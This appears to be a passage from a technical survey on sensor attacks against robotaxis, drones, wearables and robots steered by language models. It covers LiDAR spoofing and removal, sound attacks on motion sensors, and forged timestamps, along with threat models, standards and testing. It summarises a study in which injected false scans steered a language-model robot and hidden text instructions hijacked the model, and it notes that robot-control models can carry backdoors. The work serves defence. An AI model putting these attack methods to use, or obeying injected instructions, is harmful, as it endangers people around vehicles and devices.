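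D = w₁ · (difference in direction) + w₂ · (difference in speed),

where the differences are between the LiDAR estimate and dead reckoning, and w₁ and w₂ are weights. If D exceeds a threshold, the software discards the LiDAR position and relies on dead reckoning. After the attack, it restarts SLAM.

In simulations on two courses, with settings tuned on other courses, 96 percent of the detector's alarms were correct (precision), and it caught 97 percent of the errors caused by the attack (recall). The defense also stopped the sharp rise in position error that otherwise followed the attack.

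The precision would be lower in everyday driving because attacks are rare. If a fifth of the test measurements came from attacks, a precision of 0.96 would mean that the detector wrongly flagged about 1 percent of the normal measurements. At ten checks a second, it would raise a false alarm about every ten seconds, unless the software waited for several flagged measurements in a row.

Dead reckoning is also accurate only for a short time, because of drift. Suppose a car travels at a steady speed v and its gyroscope has a constant error ω. The error in heading after a time t is ωt, and the car's estimated position is off to the side by about

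½ · v · ω · t²,

with ω in radians per second. At 36 km/h, a gyroscope error of 0.1 degrees per second puts the position off by 0.29 meters after about 6 seconds and by 3 meters after about 19. A gyroscope ten times as accurate would extend those times to about 18 and 59 seconds. Switching to dead reckoning therefore gives the vehicle time to stop safely or leave the area, but an attacker who can keep the laser on it for longer may still cause a large error.

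Nagata and colleagues assume that the motion sensors are working correctly. If an attacker used sound to disturb the IMU instead of attacking the LiDAR, the two estimates would also disagree, and the software would discard a correct LiDAR position and follow the false motion readings. An attacker who cannot reach the LiDAR might therefore still get the vehicle to stop using it. Wheel sensors would help because sound does not turn the wheels, and with three estimates the software could look for the one that disagrees with the other two.

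Attacking both sensors so that they agree would be much harder because the false rotation would have to match the false scans from moment to moment. No one has yet controlled a flying drone's gyroscope that precisely from a distance. Nagata and colleagues did not test attacks on the motion sensors.

### Smaller position errors

A check on speed and direction works best when the attack causes a sudden jump. *DisorientLiDAR* (Lao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that removes LiDAR points instead of adding them. The attacker uses a copy of the localization model to find the roadside surfaces the model relies on most, then covers those surfaces with black cloth that absorbs infrared light. Timing randomization and pulse fingerprinting do not help against this attack or against mirrors.

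They first simulated the attack on Autoware's localization software by removing six areas from the scans at a crossroads. The estimated position shifted by 0.28 meters at one point and 0.5 meters at the next, compared with a drive without the attack. GPS and an IMU did not prevent the error because Autoware used them for a starting estimate, which the LiDAR match then refined. GPS helped return the estimated path to normal after the vehicle left the area.

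An error of 0.28 meters is close to the 0.29 meters that can take a car out of its lane, but it may be too small for a motion check to detect. If the error builds up over two seconds, it changes the apparent speed by only 0.14 meters per second. A threshold low enough to detect that change would cause more false alarms.

Lao and colleagues also tested the cloth outdoors with a VLP-16 and three learned models that estimated movement from LiDAR alone. For one pair of scans, hiding a single area raised the error of the model GeoTransformer from 0.13 to 5.95 meters. The model estimated almost no movement although the vehicle had moved, an error that comparison with a wheel sensor would easily reveal. They chose that pair of scans because it looked vulnerable, and the two figures come from separate drives, so the result does not show how often the attack would work.

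The cloth is visible to a camera, so Lao and colleagues suggest looking for places where the image shows an object but the LiDAR returns few or no points. They have not tested this check, and ordinary dark or shiny surfaces could also trigger it.

### Old data with a new timestamp

Comparing sensors is useful only when their measurements describe the same moment. Cameras and LiDARs take measurements at different rates, so the software pairs each image with the scan whose timestamp is closest, as long as the gap is within a set tolerance. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat et al., 2025) describes an attack called DejaVu that exploits this step. The attacker leaves the images and scans unchanged but makes the software pair measurements from different times.

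On KITTI, delaying the LiDAR by one scan, about a tenth of a second, cut the detector MVXNet's average precision for cars from 84.1 to 9.7. Delaying the camera had almost no effect. On nuScenes, the newer detector BEVFusion's score fell from 88.8 to 30.5 with the LiDAR delayed by one frame, and to 9.6 with both sensors delayed.

The drop includes cars that were detected in the wrong place, so it does not mean that nine out of ten cars disappeared. A vehicle driving at 50 km/h moves 1.4 meters in a tenth of a second, so a scan delayed by that long puts a parked car 1.4 meters from its present position. Under KITTI's usual overlap rule for cars, which is as strict as the one in ATLAS, a box that far out of place counts as a miss even if the vehicle would still brake for it. An error of that size could matter more for a car crossing the vehicle's path.

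Object tracking depended more on the camera. Delaying the camera images by three frames cut a standard tracking score by 73 percent. When both sensors lagged by five frames, the score fell by only 1.4 percent, because the images and scans still matched. Comparing the two would not reveal the delay, although both would be half a second out of date.

DejaVu requires access to the vehicle's internal network, for example through the diagnostic port, a flaw in the entertainment system or a part tampered with before delivery. The attacker can then disrupt the shared clock, forge timestamps on a compromised sensor computer, or impersonate a sensor and replay old measurements. Shahriar and colleagues demonstrated the clock attack on a network of four small computers that played back recorded data. In a driving simulator, they replayed old LiDAR scans to Autoware. In one case the simulated car hit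 an oncoming truck, and in another it braked for a vehicle that had already passed. They did not test a physical vehicle, where network delays might make the timing harder to control.

They also built a detector that measures how well camera and LiDAR features match over three consecutive messages. It reached an AUC of 0.97 on KITTI and 0.99 on nuScenes when the delay was constant, but only 0.92 and 0.88 when the delay varied randomly. Signed timestamps from secure hardware, checked against more than one clock, would address the cause more directly. Ordinary software signatures would stop an outsider from impersonating a sensor, but not an attacker who controls the computer that signs the messages.

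## Choosing a threat model

Defenses against intruders on a vehicle's network don't protect its sensors from a laser at the roadside. A threat model describes the goal, knowledge, access and resources of each attacker the designer plans for. It should also list the attackers the designer leaves out.

In *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026) consider six sources of attack on a robot that takes its plans from a language model, from someone on the same wireless network to someone who wires extra hardware between a sensor and the robot's computer. They exclude physical destruction, tampering with the language model before delivery, nation-state capabilities, and attackers who already have privileged access. A list like this gives customers specific assumptions to dispute, unlike a promise that a product is "secure against sensor attacks".

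### Describing the attacker

It is easiest to start from the harm and work backward. The table shows an example based on Sato and colleagues' road tests.

| Item | Example: hiding a pedestrian from a robotaxi |
| --- | --- |
| Harm | A collision at city speed |
| Goal | The detector misses the pedestrian until the car can no longer stop |
| Access | A public roadside, without touching the car |
| Knowledge of the sensor | The LiDAR's type and height, and for some types the rough timing of its scan |
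| Knowledge of the model | None |
| Equipment | About $2,300 in parts, plus the use of a laboratory |
| Distance | From 70 meters down to 20 |
| Time on target | 3 seconds at 60 km/h, or 30 scans |
| Tolerance for detection | The car must not react for 3 seconds, but someone may find the device later |

A threat model should list the attacker's knowledge of the sensor separately from their knowledge of the model that processes its data. Attackers can usually buy the same sensor and study it, and most studies in the out-of-band review by Xiao and colleagues assume they do something similar. Keeping the sensor's type secret therefore offers little protection. Keeping the model secret helps only against attacks that depend on the model, and the strongest laser attacks do not.

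Which defenses are useful depends on how well the attacker can tolerate being detected. An insurance customer who fakes exercise has to go unnoticed for months, so an occasional check may be enough to deter them. Someone who wants to stop a robotaxi in traffic may not care if the car recognizes the attack, because the car's safe response is to stop.

### Five kinds of access

An attacker with access to the scene places or alters objects, for example by setting up a mirror, hanging a dark cloth or scratching a lens cover. They don't have to time the attack and can leave before it takes effect, but the object stays behind as evidence.

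A nearby transmitter, such as a laser, lamp, loudspeaker or antenna, gives the attacker more control and leaves less physical evidence. But the attacker or a device must be within range at the right moment, usually with a clear path to the sensor.

The wearer has the device all day and can make any movement a human body can. In fitness tracking the wearer may be the attacker, but in gait authentication the attacker is someone else who carries the device.

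An attacker on the data path is malicious software or an intruder on an internal network, and the main defenses are authentication and access control.

A supply-chain attacker tampers with a sensor, a software package or a model before the owner receives it. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 96 papers on robots controlled by large pretrained models, gives the examples of a robot-control model with a hidden backdoor and a tampered copy of SROS2. SROS2 adds authentication and encryption to ROS 2, a widely used framework for robot software. An owner who installed the tampered copy would give the attacker access to the data path it was supposed to protect.

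### How practical the attacks are

In their review, Xiao and colleagues score out-of-band attacks by the knowledge they require, their longest demonstrated range, and the cost and size of the equipment. Sound attacks on motion sensors score poorly on size because they usually need an audio amplifier. The review lists their longest range as 7.7 meters, although Gao and colleagues manipulated a phone's gyroscope from 10.3 meters. Radio attacks generally have a short range and often need equipment that costs more than $10,000. Jin and colleagues' attacks on LiDARs are an exception. Most of these attacks needed less than $200 of equipment once the right frequencies were known.

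Some of these scores combine the best results from several papers, so a type of attack can look more practical than it was in any single experiment. Xiao and colleagues also warn that researchers tend to choose threat models in which their attacks succeed. Their review leaves out false LiDAR pulses, which count as in-band.

An earlier review, *SoK* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022), covers 71 papers on self-driving cars, drones and automated guided vehicles. It rates laser attacks on LiDAR as costing more than $1,000, hard for the victim to notice and possible from more than 5 meters away. It also counts 103 combinations of a sensor attack and a function it could disrupt. Researchers had demonstrated only 26 of these. Xu and colleagues believe most of the other 77 could use existing techniques, but they tested their own two new methods only on recorded data and in simulation. The count is therefore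 more useful for finding gaps in the research than for identifying proven threats.

Xu and colleagues left out jamming because it gives the attacker little control and is easy to detect. That choice is harder to justify now that high-frequency laser removal, which resembles jamming, is among the most effective attacks on LiDAR.

### From a sensor error to an accident

How far an error spreads depends on where it enters. According to Xu and colleagues, false IMU readings can reach a drone's controller directly and destabilize the drone without affecting any plan. A false LiDAR object has to change the planned movement before it can affect the controller. Some errors pass through the loop of sensing and action twice. For example, sound can disturb a camera's stabilizer, which blurs the image and causes a wrong label.

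Xiao and colleagues explain that a drone's feedback controller absorbs most of the rapid false vibrations, above about 5 hertz in one study, as it would gusts of wind. But it also corrects for slower false readings, which moves a drone that was flying steadily.

The end-to-end review by Zhang, Luo and colleagues covers 121 papers and describes each error by its precision, persistence, size and distance from the vehicle. For example, a false car has to appear close to cause hard braking directly, but faking a dense object within 5 meters is difficult. The reviewers suggest that a moving false car farther away might work better, because the software could predict that it will cross the vehicle's path.

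The design of the driving software can stop an error from spreading. Some researchers have attacked the neural network that predicts how other vehicles will move. Baidu's Apollo uses that network only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings, and it may make no prediction for an object that is barely moving. According to Zhang, Luo and colleagues, an attack that makes the network expect a parked car to pull out would therefore fail against Apollo.

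Other errors lead to larger ones. In a test on a recorded drive, the reviewers changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker dropped the car and started a new track, which was too short for the software to predict where the vehicle would go. The reviewers changed the label directly, so the test shows the effects of a wrong label but not how easily an attacker could cause one.

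The largest gap in this evidence is the lack of tests against sensor fusion. Of 59 attacks on object detection or localization in the review, researchers had tested only four against a system that combined sensors.

### Robots controlled by language models

Some robots now send a description of their surroundings to a large language model, which chooses the next movement. Dorzhiev (2026), in *RIPA*, tested how such a robot reacts to false LiDAR data. The robot's software divides 360 distance readings into eight sectors, keeps the shortest distance in each, and writes a short text listing the clear sectors. It adds this text to the model's standing instructions.

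This is a data injection attack, in which a program on the robot's internal network publishes false scans in place of the real ones. When every reading was 3.5 meters, the model drove the robot forward. A false obstacle 30 centimeters ahead made it turn left, and false obstacles on all sides made it stop. It also stopped when only the way forward was clear. Each of the three attacks worked in all 30 runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

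Turning away from an obstacle 30 centimeters ahead is a sensible response to the data, and a conventional planner would probably do the same. As Dorzhiev points out, the perfect score shows that nothing checked the scans against another sensor or earlier scans. It doesn't show that language models are easier to deceive than other controllers, because the study didn't test any others. The study also ran in simulation, without a live LiDAR feed competing with the false one.

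An attacker with this access could simply send commands to the motors. Dorzhiev argues that false scans are harder to notice, because the robot's logs would show a reasonable reaction to an obstacle. Authentication on the internal network would prevent both attacks, but ROS 2's default setup does not include it.

The software keeps only the shortest distance in each sector of a scan, so an attacker with a laser could make a whole sector appear blocked by adding a single false point, unless a filter removed the point first. To hide a real obstacle, the attacker would have to remove every nearby point in the sector. The experiment itself did not involve a laser.

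### Use outside research

There is no public record of anyone outside research causing harm with a laser aimed at a LiDAR, sound aimed at a motion sensor, or a computed perturbation of depth or motion data. Kim, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues searched the code repositories and community websites of open-source drone software for discussions of six types of sensor attack, and found discussions of only one, the jamming of satellite navigation (*A Systematic Study of Physical Sensor Attack Hardness*, 2024).

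The lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that nobody has tried. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that an attacker's laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can cause the same failure. A vehicle that stores only its list of detected objects would have no record of the false pulses, and investigators might blame the detector.

Simpler interference does happen. In 2023, activists in San Francisco stopped driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their hoods, which took no technical knowledge. Online shops sell motorized cradles that rock a phone or watch to raise its step count. These cases involve access to the scene and to the wearer, the easiest kinds to get.

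### Worst-case or demonstrated attacks

One view is that designers should plan for the strongest attacker physics allows, because attack hardware keeps improving. Two-pulse fingerprinting, for example, looked like a strong defense for only about a year. A car sold today may be on the road for more than a decade, and its owner won't replace the LiDAR every time a new attack appears.

The opposing view is that designers should plan for what attackers have actually achieved, because defenses cost money and reduce accuracy, and there is no limit to the attacks a designer can imagine. Xiao and colleagues give redundant sensors their worst rating for cost, effect on usability and maintenance. Training a model to resist attacks can also make it less accurate on normal data.

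Kim and colleagues measured how much the choice of threat model matters for drones and similar vehicles. They compared six types of attack, each in a form researchers had demonstrated and in a worst case. The demonstrated sound attack, for example, disturbs one IMU, while the worst case disturbs every IMU on board. For most attacks, they recorded false readings on real hardware, then fed them into simulations of two open-source autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4. From this they identified the conditions each attack depends on, such as a certain software version or flight mode, and checked 30,059 logs from real users for those conditions.

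The demonstrated sound attack could not have crashed any of the 101 ArduPilot vehicles in the logs, because it requires a vehicle with a single IMU and very old software. The worst-case attack could have crashed 64 percent of them, plus or minus about 9 percentage points because the sample is small. Nobody has demonstrated the worst case, since it may require playing several tones at once, and the tones interfere with each other. It is still plausible, because Gao and colleagues found that both IMUs in one autopilot were vulnerable.

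PX4 was less resistant. Disturbing one IMU crashed it in a simulation, and most attacks could have succeeded in about 61 percent of its users' configurations. A designer using PX4 would therefore gain little by planning only for demonstrated attacks.

According to the paper, 57 percent of users are vulnerable on average. This figure counts configurations that meet the conditions for an attack, but it doesn't measure how often someone could get close enough to carry one out.

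The study also shows that a defense can do harm. ArduPilot misclassified the false readings as strong vibration and activated a fail-safe, and the simulated drone crashed about 90 seconds into the test. With that fail-safe turned off, the drone stayed in the air until about 140 seconds.

The best choice probably depends on how hard the defense is to change later, though this is a judgment rather than a research finding. Hardware should withstand attacks much stronger than today's, because owners rarely replace it. Hardware defenses such as large random shifts in a LiDAR's timing and good filters in an accelerometer cost relatively little. Software can be designed for attacks closer to those already demonstrated, provided that the manufacturer keeps updating it.

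Designers can calculate the margin for better attacker hardware from physics instead of guessing. In open air, for example, a sound source 20 decibels louder has the same effect from ten times as far away. If a tone disturbs a sensor from 10 centimeters, the designer should expect the louder source to disturb it from 1 meter.

### Default attackers for six systems

The second and third columns of this table are judgments. The second lists attackers who have an obvious motive and ordinary access. The third adds attackers who need more skill or preparation but could cause deaths, serious injuries or large losses. The last column gives the evidence and its main weakness.

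| System | Assume by default | Add where harm is severe | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robotaxi | People who place objects or mirrors; a roadside laser operator who knows the LiDAR but not the model | Attacks on LiDAR and camera together; an intruder on the vehicle's network; a compromised supplier | Sato and colleagues hid a pedestrian at 60 km/h, with a human driving. Joint attacks with coordinated signals exist only in simulation. |
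| Drone or delivery robot | Bright lights and objects in its path; for drones, sound from close by; intruders on an unprotected internal network | Sound that disturbs every IMU; a device attached to the shell; tampered software | Lights stopped a drone from 7 meters. Kim and colleagues and Dorzhiev relied on simulations. |
| Headset | Sound from very close by; apps that can alter motion data | For surgery or work with machinery, sound from a stronger source; a compromised supplier | A tone made one headset lose its position from 5 to 10 centimeters. A second model showed no clear resonance. |
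| Fitness or insurance tracker | The wearer, a more active friend, and software that supplies false readings | For large payouts, organized fraud with synthetic recordings | Ten of 14 paid volunteers fooled an activity classifier. Retraining stopped them, but nobody tested the final version the same way. |
| Gait authentication | An imitator with a recording of the owner's walk; software that submits data repeatedly | For bank accounts or secure buildings, malware on the phone; an insider with a copy of the model | One trained imitator raised false acceptances from 4 to 26 percent. Results varied greatly between targets. |
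| Powered prosthesis or exoskeleton | An intruder on the wireless link or companion app; loud sound or vibration, even if accidental | Sound tuned to the device's IMU; tampering during manufacture or repair | There is only indirect evidence, from tests on separate motion sensors and activity classifiers. |

The last row is the least certain. A powered prosthesis or exoskeleton may use motion readings to time joint movements, so a wrong reading at the wrong moment could make the wearer fall. Sound might cause such a reading, but a device that also measures force or muscle activity might reject it. Since a fall can cause serious injury, manufacturers should test for this before assuming a device is safe.

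A ground robot needs less protection against sound than a drone does. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, the same false gyroscope readings that crashed a drone had no harmful effect on a rover, which doesn't have to balance itself.

### What the standards require

ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, sets out a process but does not prescribe particular defenses. The manufacturer describes possible threats and the steps an attacker would take, rates the impact and feasibility of each, and decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk. One of the standard's suggested methods rates feasibility by the time, expertise, knowledge of the target, window of opportunity and equipment an attack requires. These factors cover most of the items in the robotaxi example, where distance and time on target are both part of the window of opportunity.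 The rating should change when a paper describes cheaper equipment for an attack.

UN Regulation 155 requires this kind of process for new vehicle types sold in countries that apply the regulation. Its annex of threats includes false satellite navigation messages and the manipulation of information that a sensor collects. The annex's example of sensor manipulation is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. An attack with a laser or a tone would fit the same entry, but manufacturers have to identify those attacks themselves. Neither document applies to drones, headsets or fitness trackers.

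NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning applies to any product that contains a model. It classifies attacks by the stage of learning they target and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Most of the attacks on classifiers in this report are evasion attacks, which alter the input to a trained model. The taxonomy does not distinguish attackers by distance, equipment or time on target, so malware that rewrites a reading and a laser that shifts one can fall into the same class. A drone crash caused by false gyroscope readings, with no model involved, is outside its scope. A manufacturer therefore needs both kinds of document, one to describe the attack on the model and one to judge whether anyone could carry it out.

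### Testing against the chosen attacker

The strength of a simulated attack should be based on measurements on the sensor the product uses, because results for another LiDAR or accelerometer may not apply. If the threat model adds a safety margin, the test report should give results at both the measured strength and the higher one, so readers can see which failures occur only at the higher strength.

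The test attacker should also know about the defense. Otherwise a defense can look stronger than it is, as He and colleagues found with lens scratches. Testers should vary the attack as well, because a failure at one setting is weak evidence that the attack won't work. Kim and colleagues could at first reproduce only six of their 12 attacks. After they adjusted the strength, duration, starting time and pattern of the false signal and met the other conditions, 11 worked. For motion sensors, *IMUFUZZER* automates part of this search by generating realistic noise signals and using the vehicle's responses to guide further tests.

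Each test needs a matching run without the attack, because wind or a poor detector can cause the same failure as the attack. Kim and colleagues ran the two side by side in simulation and counted the attack as successful only if the vehicle failed in the run with the attack and not in the run without it.

Running too few trials can also give a misleading success rate. In a separate part of Dorzhiev's study, which hid instructions in text, one attack on DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded in all of the first five runs but in only 61 percent of 100. Similarly, if 30 attacks on a defense all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10 percent. The trials should also cover different distances, speeds, weather and lighting, because repeating one scan 30 times doesn't help much.

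Finally, the test should measure what the vehicle or device does with its normal tracking, sensor fusion and fail-safes switched on. Recorded data can't show this fully, because braking or turning changes what the sensors measure next. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend tests in which the system's actions affect its surroundings. For a robotaxi, the result to report is how often it hits something or brakes without cause. For an insurance tracker, it is how much false exercise the insurer rewards.
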